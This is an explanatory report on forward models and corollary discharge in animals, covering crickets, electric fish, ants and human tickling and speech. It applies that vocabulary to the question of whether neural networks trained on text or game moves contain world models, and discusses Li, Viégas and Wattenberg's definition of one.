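# Whether neural networks contain world models, and how to tell a simple predictor from a detailed one

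## What a predictive model is, in brains and in neural networks

A predictive model is a mechanism inside an animal or a machine that anticipates what will happen next. Brains appear to contain such mechanisms, and engineers build them into control systems. AI researchers call a predictive model of an environment's behaviour a "world model", and they disagree about whether neural networks trained only to predict text or game moves end up with one. The disagreement is hard to settle because a very simple mechanism can predict well. For example, a device that stores only the fact that a click follows a button press after half a second will predict the click perfectly, but it contains no information about what causes the click. Neuroscientists faced this difficulty with animals well before AI researchers faced it with networks, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from neuroscience.

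### Sensing while moving

An animal that moves changes what it senses. When a person shifts their gaze, the whole image slides across the retina, yet the scene looks still. Receptors respond the same way whether the animal or the outside world caused the change, so the nervous system has to distinguish the two causes after the receptors. Input caused by the animal's own movement is called reafference, and input caused by changes outside is called exafference; these are the standard terms given in *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020). To separate them, the nervous system needs an internal signal about what the animal is doing.

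Descartes had already noticed that the world seems to move when something pushes the eye, but not when the eye moves deliberately. In 1950, two groups, working independently, each formulated the idea clearly.

In Germany, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt studied a reflex that keeps a blowfly's view steady by turning the fly when the scene turns. When the fly turns of its own accord, the scene sweeps across its eyes in the opposite direction, but the reflex does not pull the fly back. To test whether the fly switches the reflex off while it moves, they rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which swapped left and right in the visual flow. This should have made no difference if the reflex was off, but once a fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. They proposed that the moving fly expects a visual change in a particular direction and that an internal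 signal cancels it. With the head rotated, the incoming motion was reversed, so the signal added to it and the reflex drove the fly further round. They called the signal an "efference copy", where efference means the signals sent from brain to muscle.

In the United States, Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish, covered the other, and saw similar circling. He then removed various brain regions and balance organs. The circling stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum (a visual centre) that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry called the internal signal "corollary discharge". He described an adjustment "specific for each movement with regard to its direction and speed" (quoted in Webb, 2004, *Neural mechanisms for prediction*, a review of the evidence from insects).

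### The forward model

Control engineers have a more explicit term, "forward model", for what both papers describe. A forward model takes the current state of a system and a command, and predicts the next state or the sensory input that the command will cause. Webb explains it with a car's cruise control. The controller's command sets the throttle. How much the wheels speed up depends on the engine, the current speed and the coupling between engine and wheels. How much the car speeds up also depends on the road surface and the wind, and the speedometer reading also depends on the characteristics of the speedometer. A full forward model would represent all of this to predict the speedometer reading that a throttle command will produce.

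As a function:

next state = F(state, action)

The state is the set of facts about the environment that matter for what happens next, such as the speed of the car and the slope of the road, or the position on a chessboard. In control theory, the state and the inputs together must be enough to determine the system's future behaviour. The action is the command. A transition is the change from one state to the next after an action or event, so F is a rule for transitions. Predicting a speedometer reading takes one more step, which is to work out what the instrument will show in the next state. Miall and Wolpert put the biological hypothesis in the same form in *Forward models for physiological motor control* (1996): the brain uses the current state of the motor system and the motor command to predict the next state.

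One reason to predict a speedometer reading instead of waiting for it is that it may come too late. A cruise controller that closes the throttle only when the needle reaches the limit will overshoot it. Animals have the same problem because nerve signals take time to travel. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* (Cabaraux, Gandini and colleagues, 2020) reports nerve-conduction delays in locomotor reflexes from about 10 milliseconds in a shrew to 100 in an elephant. In the paper's description of reaching, the hand arrives at the target while the delayed signals still place it short, so the controller keeps pushing and the hand overshoots. The correction then overshoots the other way. A forward model estimates where the hand is now, and the controller can act on that estimate.

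A controller can also compare its prediction with the actual reading. If the car has a flat tyre, a controller that uses only the speed will keep opening the throttle to overcome the extra friction. One that also predicts the speed can detect that the car is going slower than it should at that throttle, and therefore that something about the car has changed. The fly's nervous system faces the same task when it separates its own turning from the effect of a gust of wind. The controller can also use the mismatch to tune its commands to the particular vehicle. Cabaraux and colleagues cite psychophysical studies in which this kind of prediction error, rather than failure at the task itself, drove the learning of movements.

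Neuroscientists use "internal model" more broadly than "forward model". In *Internal models in the cerebellum*, Wolpert, Miall and Kawato also include inverse models, which compute the command needed to produce a desired movement. The claim that brains contain forward models is still a hypothesis. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of computational work on movement, presents it as one. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* rejects it, arguing that animals move through context-sensitive coordination of the body rather than by computing a simulation.

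### A copy of what?

Webb found that the 1950 papers are ambiguous about whether the efference copy is the input to the predictor or its output, and the ambiguity persists. The name suggests a copy of the command, which would be the input. But von Holst and Mittelstaedt also wrote of comparing it with the returning sensation like a photographic negative, and only a predicted sensation, the output, could be compared that way. "Corollary discharge" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the discharge leaving the motor areas or the one arriving in the sensory areas.

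The choice of name matters here because the word "copy" hides a necessary conversion. A motor command is a pattern of instructions to muscles, while the sensation that comes back may be an image sweeping over a retina. There is no obvious reason why subtracting one from the other should give a sensible result, so something has to convert the command into the sensation it will cause, and F is that conversion.

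Researchers use the terms "corollary discharge" and "efference copy" in different ways. Fukutomi and Carlson use corollary discharge for any motor-related timing signal that influences sensorimotor processing, and efference copy for the special case that cancels predictable input. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, call the distinction subtle and note that many researchers prefer the general term because the signals can branch off at many levels of the motor system. The sections below follow the convention that Webb found in research on forward models. An efference copy is a copy of the outgoing motor command that serves as input to the predictor, so it is not itself a prediction. A corollary discharge is the predictor's output, which reaches the sensory areas.

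### Predicting and planning

A forward model can also be used for planning. A cruise controller could use F to test a throttle change before making it, and leave the throttle alone if F predicts that the engine will stall. Webb points out that this "decoupled" use is not essential to the concept, since a nervous system may predict with a forward model without being able to plan with it.

An animal could have F without the other abilities that planning requires. In ordinary use, F receives the command that the body is executing at that moment. To plan, the animal must give F commands that it is not executing and keep them from reaching the muscles. If the plan has more than one step, the animal must feed each predicted state back into F as the next starting point. It also needs some way to choose among the predicted outcomes.

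*Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion* describes a six-legged walking system that uses a model in both ways. The controller contains a model of the walker's body, which helps coordinate the legs during stance. In simulations, when the walker met a novel problem, Schilling and Cruse also disconnected this model from the joint drives and used it to test possible behaviours. The walker carried out a behaviour only if it had succeeded in the internal trial. The same body model served both uses, but planning also required the disconnection and a search through possible behaviours.

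In 1943, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik combined the idea of a model with that of planning. He suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, which would let it "try out various alternatives" and choose the best (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). Many people who say "world model" today mean both the model and its use in planning, but others mean much less. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report heated conversations in which it was unclear what the participants were arguing about.

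### From models that engineers build to networks that they train

Craik thought that calculating machines, too, could model external events, and early AI researchers took up the idea and wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used one of a tabletop to answer questions about toy blocks. These models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, saying that "the world is its own best model".

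Others trained networks to predict the results of actions. *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* defines a forward model as a network that learns how a controller's immediate outputs, such as joint torques, produce results further out in the world. *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (Jordan and Rumelhart, 1991) uses learned models to train a system when an unknown process links its actions to the outcomes it should produce. The builders of these systems knew where the forward model was because they had made it a component.

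A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic applied to an input encoded as numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer on. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training. The last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how training sets the weights. A loss function measures how badly the network did on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss, and the process repeats over millions or billions of examples. During a language model's main phase of training, the loss is its error in predicting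 the next token.

This training procedure does not specify what should happen between input and output. A network trained on board games recorded only as lists of moves might learn which moves tend to follow which. Or it might learn to compute the position from the moves so far, and to derive the likely next moves from the position. Training favours whatever lowers the loss. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. But a low prediction error does not show that a system does more than that, since either kind of network could achieve it. Nobody designed whatever model a trained network holds, and finding it requires examining the network.

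The fly issues commands and senses the results, but a language model in training predicts text that people wrote. The "actions" in its data, such as the moves in a game record, are therefore mostly not its own. When the model generates text, each token it produces is added to its input, so it receives an exact copy of its last output. What the network computes from that copy is an open question.

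### Thin and thick

Webb describes a continuum from accurate, detailed internal models to simple, approximate predictors, and asks at what point the notion of a forward model becomes unnecessary. In this report, "thick" refers to the detailed end and "thin" to the simple end, though these are not Webb's terms.

A thin predictor anticipates an outcome without representing how the outcome comes about. A delayed off-switch, which mutes a sensor a fixed time after a command goes out, is about as thin as a predictor can be. A lookup table that pairs each command with an expected reading is richer, but it still doesn't represent how the command produces the reading. A thick model represents states, and how they change, in enough detail to predict the results of new actions or altered conditions. Most real mechanisms probably fall between the two.

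A cruise controller could store a single number, the speed that one notch of throttle adds. On a flat road at a steady speed, it might predict as well as a full simulation of the car. When the car tows a trailer or climbs a hill, the number is wrong, but a model that includes load and slope in its state can still give the right answer if it receives their new values. The controller could instead store a table. With ten settings each for throttle, speed, slope and load, the table would have 10,000 entries and would predict well almost anywhere inside that range. A large enough table gives the same predictions as a detailed model over the conditions it covers, so further success under those conditions cannot distinguish the two. Evidence has to come from conditions the table does not cover or from the mechanism itself. Webb's criteria for insects, which concern targeting, scaling, timing and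 adaptation, require both.

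## How biologists tell a copied command from a forward model

Webb did not mark an exact point on this continuum at which the idea of a forward model becomes unnecessary. She set out what researchers would need to find in an insect before crediting it with a forward model, and her criteria come down to four tests:

- Targeting: does the motor system enhance or suppress the particular sensory input that matters for the behaviour?
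- Scaling: do the size and timing of that effect match the feedback that the movement will cause?
- Adaptation: does the effect change when the link between movement and sensation changes?
- Pathway: can researchers find the route by which the motor signal reaches the sensory area, and the mechanism that converts it on the way?

The targeting test rules out general changes of state. When an insect becomes active, neuromodulators (chemicals that change how readily neurons respond) can alter its senses, including senses that the movement won't stimulate. The scaling test is harder to pass. A switch needs only a signal that a command was sent, but matching the size of the feedback also requires information about what the command was, and perhaps about the conditions in which the body carried it out.

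As an example of adaptation, Webb cites an experiment on crickets, which flee from puffs of air that they sense with two rear appendages called cerci. Crickets with a damaged cercus can correct the direction of their escape, but only if they have moved about freely and felt the air flow caused by their own movement. They evidently use this air flow to recalibrate, but the experiment does not show that they predict it.

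Before applying any of the tests, researchers have to show that a motor signal inside the nervous system causes the change in sensation, because movement also alters sensation through the body. Webb's example is the flying cockroach, which has two groups of large wind-sensitive neurons in its abdomen. Flight strongly suppresses the ventral group, but this seems to be partly because the cerci change position in flight and pinch the nerve. The dorsal group fires in rhythm with the wingbeat. Some of that rhythm comes from the cerci swinging and some from the wind that each wingbeat makes, and only the rest comes from a signal that travels down from the motor centres in the thorax.

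Fukutomi and Carlson describe two ways to separate the effects of a motor command from those of sensory feedback. An experimenter can move the sense organ for the animal, so that any change in processing must come from feedback because the animal issued no command. Or the experimenter can block the movement and record the commands that would have produced it, which physiologists call fictive movement. Any change must then come from the command, since the movement never happens. In crayfish, certain visual neurons stopped responding when the animal moved its eye, but they also stopped when the experimenter moved it, so feedback could account for both results.

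### The singing cricket

A male field cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together. The song exceeds 100 decibels at its source, and the cricket's ears are on its front legs. Without protection, the noise would make its hearing less sensitive, yet behavioural experiments had shown that crickets respond to outside sounds while singing. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig worked out how they do this in a series of experiments that Fukutomi and Carlson describe.

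They needed to record from inside single neurons during song, and crickets rarely sing during such recordings. Hedwig had found that injecting acetylcholine or similar drugs into the brain reliably starts the song. He had also built an optical system that measured the wings' position 5,000 times a second.

The auditory neurons fired at a lower rate in response to the cricket's own song than to 100-decibel pulses played when it was at rest, which suggested that something was inhibiting them. Poulet and Hedwig then removed one forewing so that the cricket made its singing movements silently. Inhibitory signals still reached the auditory neurons in phase with the wing movement, so the sound could not have caused them. To test whether feedback from the wing joints and muscles was the cause, they cut the motor and sensory nerves other than the auditory ones and recorded the song commands from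 the stump of the wing nerve. The inhibition continued in phase with the commands.

One auditory neuron, the omega neuron or ON1, normally responds to each burst of the cricket's own song after 15 to 20 milliseconds. When Poulet and Hedwig played sounds to a silently singing cricket, ON1 responded less, and the reduction closely matched the times at which its response to the cricket's own song would have peaked. The inhibition therefore has the right delay and about the right duration to reduce the response to the cricket's own song. *Local prothoracic auditory neurons in Ensifera*, a review covering crickets and their relatives, describes inhibition both in ON1 and at the endings of the auditory nerve fibres. The inhibition at the nerve endings also persisted during fictive singing without forewings.

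Poulet and Hedwig later found the neuron responsible, making this one of the clearest pathways in the field. The neuron, called a "corollary discharge interneuron", receives input in the part of the nervous system that drives the wings, but it does not help generate the song. When they activated it, the auditory neurons went quiet, and when they silenced it during singing, the inhibition disappeared.

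The cricket's corollary discharge interneuron sends branches to every ganglion of the central nervous system, which suggested that it might suppress other senses too. *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* tested this for the wind-sensing neurons connected to the cerci. These neurons are inhibited as the wings open, before any sound, whereas the corollary discharge interneuron fires as the wings close. Driving the interneuron with injected current had no effect on the wind-sensing neuron under study, so a second pathway with its own timing must exist. This is good evidence that corollary discharges are targeted, and it shows that wiring alone can suggest a function that a neuron does not have.

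The cricket's inhibitory current is accurately timed, but Webb reports that its strength does not appear to scale with the amplitude of the wing movements that make the sound. As far as this evidence goes, the mechanism is a simple predictor, since a switch with a fixed delay and a fixed strength would do the same job without any information about wings, air or loudness.

The locust is an even simpler case. Like the fly, it has a reflex that steers it to keep its view steady, and its nervous system inhibits this reflex during an escape turn. Webb describes this as little more than gating a sensory channel, which is either open or shut. She adds that even gating may require predicting when the unwanted input will come and how long it will last, because sensory effects lag behind a command and often outlast it.

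### Three predictors in one fish

African mormyrid fish make brief electric pulses with an organ at the base of the tail. They are unusually convenient to study because each command produces one pulse. An experimenter can paralyse the fish with curare, which stops the organ from producing pulses, and still record the commands from an electrode beside the tail. The experimenter can then deliver an artificial pulse at any delay after a command, or leave it out. With this method, researchers found that signals from a single command centre affect each of three electrical senses differently.

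The fish's communication sense detects the pulses of other fish, so its own pulse is noise. When the fish's brain sends the command for a pulse, an inhibitory signal reaches the first relay of this pathway just before the sensory nerve fires, and stops the relay neurons from responding. Like the locust's gate, this block is either on or off. But failing the scaling test is informative only if the feedback varies, and the sensory nerve in this pathway fires in much the same way whatever the strength of the pulse, so a predictor would have no variation in size to match.

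A second sense, active electrolocation, detects how nearby objects distort the fish's own pulse. Its neurons respond more strongly to input that arrives 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command. This is also a gate, but it lets the self-generated input through.

The passive sense, which detects the weak electric fields of prey, poses a harder problem. The fish's own pulse is much stronger than those fields and disturbs the receptors in a complicated pattern for about 100 milliseconds. A simple block would leave the fish unable to sense prey for that long. Curtis Bell found that the fish subtracts the disturbance instead. He gave a paralysed fish an artificial pulse after each command and recorded from neurons in the brain region where the sensory nerves end. At first the neurons responded with a long, complex change in firing, but over several minutes of pairing the response shrank markedly.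 When Bell stopped the pulses, the neurons responded to the command alone, which they had not done before, with roughly the original response turned upside down. This new response gradually faded because there were no more pulses to cancel.

Removing the stimulus left only the prediction, so Bell could compare its shape directly with that of the signal it had been cancelling. After a few minutes, the prediction had come to fit a stimulus that the experimenter supplied, which a fixed gate could not do. The anatomy suggests how this happens, because fibres carrying motor signals meet electrosensory input on the same neurons, in an arrangement like that of the cerebellum. When a motor input regularly arrives just before the neuron fires, the connection between them weakens, and over many repetitions this cancels the predictable part of the response.

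However, a stored waveform played after each command would also explain Bell's result. Such a waveform is close to a lookup table with one entry and would not represent how the electric field arises. Changing the conditions provides a stronger test. In *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019) noted that earlier work had covered only low, regular pulse rates. Fish raise their rate when they forage, flee or explore, which is when interference would do the most harm. They found that cancellation learned at low rates remained accurate when the rate jumped. If each disturbance lasts 100 milliseconds, successive disturbances overlap above ten pulses a second, so the total input differs from anything the fish encountered while learning at low rates.

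This counts against the simplest kind of table, with one memorised response per situation, but explaining it does not require a detailed model of the fish's surroundings. If the disturbances simply add together, adding copies of one stored waveform could still cancel them. The experiments also tested only one kind of change, an abrupt move from low to high rates. *Learning to generalize* (Longtin, 2019), a commentary on the study, describes nervous systems as separating self-generated signals by creating "an internal model of the world". The experiments support a more limited claim, that this fish learns to predict one sensory consequence and that the prediction holds at more than one pulse rate.

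The communication pathway isn't completely fixed either. A mormyrid's pulse can lengthen with age, or over days as its testosterone changes, so the corollary discharge has to change its timing to match. Martin Jarzyna, in Bruce Carlson's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, recorded at every step of the pathway within individual fish. The team compared fish with short and long pulses, including hormone-treated fish and different species, according to WashU's *New research reveals how brains update their predictions* (2026). Neuroscience News reports that all the timing adjustments converge on one small cluster of neurons, the mesencephalic command-associated nucleus.

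A hormone could lengthen the fish's pulse and separately delay the corollary discharge, keeping the two aligned without any comparison between prediction and sensation. Their alignment therefore does not by itself show that the fish learned from a mismatch between the two. Bell's experiment gives clearer evidence of adaptation through feedback because the experimenter changed the sensory input directly.

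### Ants and people

The gates in crickets and fish take little input beyond the command, but ants appear to use more. CORDIS's *Ant navigation*, a report on an EU-funded project's work up to June 2024, describes ants held on top of an air-supported ball that acts as a treadmill. A cylindrical screen around the ant shows a reconstruction of its natural habitat. The ants keep navigating in this setup, and the experimenters can change how the scene responds to each movement.

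In one experiment, the researchers made the scene move the wrong way when the ant turned, a virtual version of rotating the blowfly's head. From the ants' behaviour, the researchers concluded that ants steer by the mismatch between the motion they see and the motion they expect from their own movement, rather than by the motion they see alone. The expected motion depended on the motor command, on proprioception (the sense of the body's position and movement) and on the appearance of the scene, because some scenes should produce more visual motion than others during the same turn.

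In the notation of the forward model, F(state, action), the cricket's inhibition needs only the action, while the ant's prediction also needs the state, because it changes with the surroundings even if the command stays the same. This puts the ant closer to having a detailed predictor, although perhaps not by much. A mechanism that multiplied the expected motion by a rough measure of how much detail the scene contains might behave the same way without representing where things are. The ant study also mentions that ants spontaneously compensate after a strong sensorimotor defect, but it does not connect this to the predictor. The team's neural models show how an insect brain could produce such behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a traced pathway.

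The best-known experiment in people concerns tickling. *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) describes how subjects used their left hand to move one robotic arm, which made a second arm move its foam tip across their right palm. The experimenters delayed the touch by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds after the hand movement, and the subjects rated the sensation. The longer the delay, the more ticklish the touch felt. None of the subjects had noticed the delays, so they could not have been adjusting their ratings to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

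Blakemore and colleagues explain the result with a forward model that predicts touch at the moment of movement. A delayed touch arrives later than predicted, so the prediction cancels less of it. The experiment shows that the attenuation fades over a few hundred milliseconds. On its own, it does not show that the brain predicts what the touch will be like, because a gate that dampened all touch on the palm and then gradually reopened could produce the same ratings.

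Experiments on speech help show what the prediction contains. When people say a syllable such as "ah", their auditory cortex responds less than when they later listen to a recording of it. Whitford and Ford report that this reduction disappears when an experimenter distorts the sound of the voice as the person speaks. The person vocalises and hears the sound immediately in both cases, so a gate triggered by vocalising should dampen the response to both sounds. They conclude that the signal carries precise information about the expected sound. However, the distorted sound might provoke a larger response in anyone who hears it, which an experimenter could check by playing it to a silent listener.

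Evidence of adaptation in people is less direct. Many people who lose a limb continue to feel it and can at first "move" this phantom, but they often lose the ability with time. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that the forward model initially predicts movement after each command but, because no movement follows, gradually learns to predict none. When patients move their intact hand beside a mirror placed along the midline of the body, its reflection appears where the missing hand would be, and most of them quickly feel that they can move the phantom again. On this account, the mirror provides the feedback that updates the model. The explanation fits the facts, but nobody measured the prediction itself in these patients, as Bell could in the fish.

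### Lookup tables and articulated emulators

A mechanism could pass the tests of targeting, scaling and adaptation and still be a lookup table, because a table can reproduce a system's input-output behaviour. In *The emulation theory of representation* (2004), the philosopher Rick Grush calls a forward model an "emulator" because it reproduces the input-output behaviour of the system under control, which for movement is the body.

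An emulator can be a large memory of past commands and the feedback that followed them. Given a new command, it finds the closest match and returns the associated feedback. Grush contrasts this with an articulated emulator, which has a component for each significant variable of the body. In his example, the firing rate of one group of neurons corresponds to the elbow angle, and that of another to the arm's angular inertia, or resistance to being turned. Changing the elbow angle changes the inertia of the real arm, so the first group excites the second in a corresponding way. The emulator's components affect one another as the parts of the arm do, and a "measurement" of them can provide mock feedback.

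Grush says that for giving a controller quick feedback, it does not matter whether the brain's emulator is a lookup table or an articulated model. Both kinds also need to adapt to stay accurate, because limbs grow and muscles strengthen or weaken, so the same command has different results from one year to the next.

The way they adapt could still distinguish a table from an articulated emulator. Suppose someone straps a weight to a person's forearm. A table would have to replace its entries one movement at a time, so its predictions for untried movements would stay wrong. An articulated emulator could change one quantity, the inertia, and improve its predictions for many untried movements together. A table that interpolated between neighbouring entries would also improve on movements close to those already tried, so the most useful trials are those far from the ones used in training. Dempsey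 and colleagues' jump in pulse rate is a modest version of this approach.

Grush develops the articulated version with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a system from noisy measurements. In simplified notation, each cycle has two steps:

predicted state = V × previous estimate + effect of the command

new estimate = predicted state + k × correction

V is a matrix that describes how the state changes by itself from one moment to the next. To correct its prediction, the filter works out what the sensors should read in the predicted state, compares this with the actual reading, and calculates how far the state would have to shift to remove the mismatch. The fraction k, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that shift to apply. It is high when the sensors are reliable and low when the prediction is more reliable. A table of commands and feedback could not make this correction,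 because it holds no estimate of the state.

### The objection from plain feedback

Webb considers an argument from Karniel that even a simple feedback mechanism can be described as containing a predictor, which could make the whole question trivial. Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025), in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, describe the typical design. The controller senses the current state, subtracts it from the desired state to get an error, and issues a command that reduces the error. One could call the desired state both a high-level command and a prediction of the state that should result from carrying it out. On that reading, a thermostat set to 20 degrees predicts 20 degrees and responds to prediction errors, so every feedback controller has a forward model of sorts.

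Webb replies that the mechanism merely copies the goal. The purpose of a forward model is to derive a prediction from the command, and this mechanism needs no process for doing that. The thermostat's "prediction" stays at 20 degrees even if someone opens a window or the boiler breaks down, because nothing in the device calculates the effect of the heating.

Grush's filter also supports her reply. If k is 1, the filter always applies the whole correction, so the controller receives exactly what the sensors report, as in ordinary feedback control. If k is 0, the controller relies on the model alone. Plain feedback is thus one limit of a continuous range, which is probably why Karniel's description seems natural, but at that limit the forward model's prediction has no effect on what the controller receives.

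To establish a forward model, researchers have to show more than that an animal responds to a mismatch between expected and actual input, since a thermostat does that with a fixed goal. They also have to show that the expected input depends on the command, and preferably on the state too. The evidence from ants meets this requirement better than the evidence from most insects, because the ants' expected input changes with the visual detail of the scene, and a fixed goal would not.

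### Scoring the cases

In *Corollary discharge across the animal kingdom* (2008), Trinity Crapse and Marc Sommer sorted the same kinds of signal by what the nervous system uses them for. Their lower-order class covers reflex inhibition and sensory filtering, with examples including nematodes, tadpoles, crayfish and the singing cricket. Their higher-order class covers analysing and stabilising sensation, as in bats and mormyrid fish, and planning and learning movements, as in monkeys and songbirds. Higher-order signals tend to reach later stages of sensory processing.

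This classification helps compare functions, but it doesn't measure how much calculation produces a signal. A gate can serve an elaborate sense, as the 6-to-11-millisecond window does in active electrolocation. Webb's tests also don't rank the animals on a single scale from simple to detailed predictors, because the evidence of learning is strongest for Bell's fish, while the evidence that a prediction depends on the surroundings is strongest for the ant.

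| Case | Targeted at the relevant input | Timing matches | Size or content matches | Adapts when the link changes | Pathway found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locust, escape turn | Yes, the steering reflex | Some match likely needed, none reported | No, simple gating | No result reported | No result reported |
| Cricket, singing | Yes, with a separate pathway for wind sensing | Yes, closely | No, strength does not follow wing movement | No result reported | Yes, down to one neuron |
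| Electric fish, communication sense | Yes | Yes, a narrow window after the command | Little to match, since the input barely varies | Timing follows pulse length, but perhaps without learning from feedback | Yes |
| Electric fish, passive sense | Yes | Yes, over about 100 milliseconds | Yes, an inverted copy of the response | Yes, within minutes, and carries over to higher pulse rates | Largely |
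| Ant, virtual reality | Yes, motion of the scene | No result reported | Yes, varies with the scene, but no figures reported | Compensates for a defect, with no shown link to the predictor | No, modelled only |
| Human, self-tickling | Yes, touch on the palm | Yes, ticklishness rises with delay | Not tested by the delays | Indirect, from phantom limbs | No result reported |
| Human, speech | Yes, the sound of the voice | No result reported | Yes, distortion removes the suppression | No result reported | Source identified, full circuit disputed |

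## Choosing which claim to test

The singing cricket and the ant both anticipate the results of their own movements, but the evidence supports a weaker claim about the cricket than about the ant. Claims about neural networks differ in strength at least as much, and researchers use the term "world model" for many of them.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions about a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In *Does AI Understand the World* (2023), Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, concluded that it "did indeed build a world model", because its activations appeared to capture the board position and the legal moves. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts that the network encodes the board and uses this encoding to predict moves. But she thinks it remains to be shown that the encoding is abstract, or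 efficient enough for the kind of reasoning people do about a game. Ng and Mitchell mostly agree about what is inside the network but disagree about what counts as a world model, so measuring the board encoding more precisely would not settle their disagreement.

*From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces the term "world model" in machine learning to 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent could learn a simulator of its environment and plan with it. The term now also covers systems that generate 3D scenes, video and playable games. In these uses, the world model is usually a whole network built for the purpose. Whether a network contains a world model is a separate question. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a network can be a world model in the 2018 sense without containing one in their sense.

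### Three claims of increasing strength

Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner using camera images. The weakest claim is that the network has a state map, meaning that its activations encode where the robot is on the floor plan. A stronger claim is that it has a transition model, which computes the robot's next position from its current position and a motor command. The strongest is that it can run this model on hypothetical cases, for example to work out where a series of turns would lead without making them, or how the best route would change if someone moved the sofa.

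Control theory separates the same parts. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) distinguishes observation, state and dynamics. For the robot, these are the camera image, its position and how its position changes. A state map covers only the state. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) defines a world model by its dynamics, the function F(state, action) of a forward model, and adds that it should generate and compare alternative futures, including counterfactual ones. An encoding of the robot's position is not a world model under this definition, however precise it is.

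A network can have a state map without a transition model. In a chess game, it could work out what is on each square by finding the last move that affected that square, and repeat this from the full list of moves after each new one. It would always have the correct position without computing it from the previous position. A transition model does need states to work on, although they may be in a form that researchers have not learned to read.

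### A definition of a state map

Li and colleagues' definition formalises the weakest claim. In it, an observation function, such as a camera, turns the world into data, and the network turns the data into an output. Researchers can split the network's computation at an intermediate layer, so that the first part produces activations and the second part turns them into the output. The world model is a simplified version of the world that someone can read from those activations.

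The worked example is the "sentiment neuron". In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever described a network they had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best systems of the time.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the sentiment case |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | People writing reviews, including their emotions |
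| α | Observation function | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | Input to the network | The text of a review |
| f₁ | First part of the computation | The intermediate calculations |
| Z | Activations | The activations of the neurons |
| g | Simple function of the activations | Reading the value of one neuron |
| M | World model | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | Simple description of the world | A person labelling the sentiment |
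| f₂ | Rest of the computation | The final calculations |
| Y | Output | The next character |

The activations contain a world model if, for every state w of the world,

φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Each side of the equation is a route from the world to M. On the left, a person judges the writer's sentiment. On the right, the writer's sentiment shapes the text, the network processes it, and g maps the neuron's activation to M. The neuron contains a model of sentiment if both routes give the same result.

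Real networks rarely match perfectly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, but they don't specify how good it has to be. They think results well above chance can be enough to show that a network has learned more than memorised surface statistics. But a network that matches only loosely may combine a partial model with miscellaneous heuristics, in which case the model explains only some of its behaviour.

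Without limits on g and φ₁, every network would pass, because a researcher could choose any g and define φ₁ as whatever the right-hand side produces. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions specified in advance. Often g is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to read off a chosen fact. For the sentiment neuron, g is even simpler because it uses only one activation. A complicated g could work out the sentiment by itself from activations that merely preserved the text. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, a "simple" φ₁ is one that people can understand, which in practice often means one that a human labeller can apply.

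In the sentiment case, labellers see only the review, so their agreement with the neuron cannot show whether it tracks the writer's mood or only the tone of the text. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the neuron on paid reviews whose writers had separately given their real opinions.

### Conditions that exclude trivial cases

A network could satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add conditions. In their notation, g∘f₁ means applying f₁ and then g.

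A world model is *learned* if the input does not already contain it in an equally simple form. In symbols, there is no simple function h from X to M such that h = g∘f₁. "Simple" has to mean much the same for the input as for the activations. If g can use only one neuron, h can use only one position in the text. No single character reveals a review's sentiment, so the sentiment neuron passes this test, but the test is an easy one. If both functions could be linear and the input were a list of word counts, h could give each word a score and might predict sentiment fairly well from words such as "terrible".

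Data often contain more information about the world than they seem to. Li and colleagues note that counts of which words occur near each other already hold a rough linear model of relations such as that between country and capital. Finding a linear map of geography inside a language model therefore does not by itself show that the network learned one. Measurements over time can mislead in the same way. Suppose a network receives one measurement at a time from a system whose state has n variables. Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 successive measurements are usually enough to recover the state, up to a smooth distortion. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, so five readings of the angle are usually enough. A network that seems to have learned the speed might only have stored the last few readings.

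A world model is *emergent* if the output does not contain it in a simple form either, so that there is no simple function h from Y to M for which h∘f₂ = g. If engineers train a network to classify reviews as positive or negative, it is no surprise to find sentiment in its activations, because the task almost requires it. Radford's network, by contrast, had to produce only the next character. "Emergent" is also commonly used for an ability that appears suddenly during training, but Li and colleagues do not use it in that sense.

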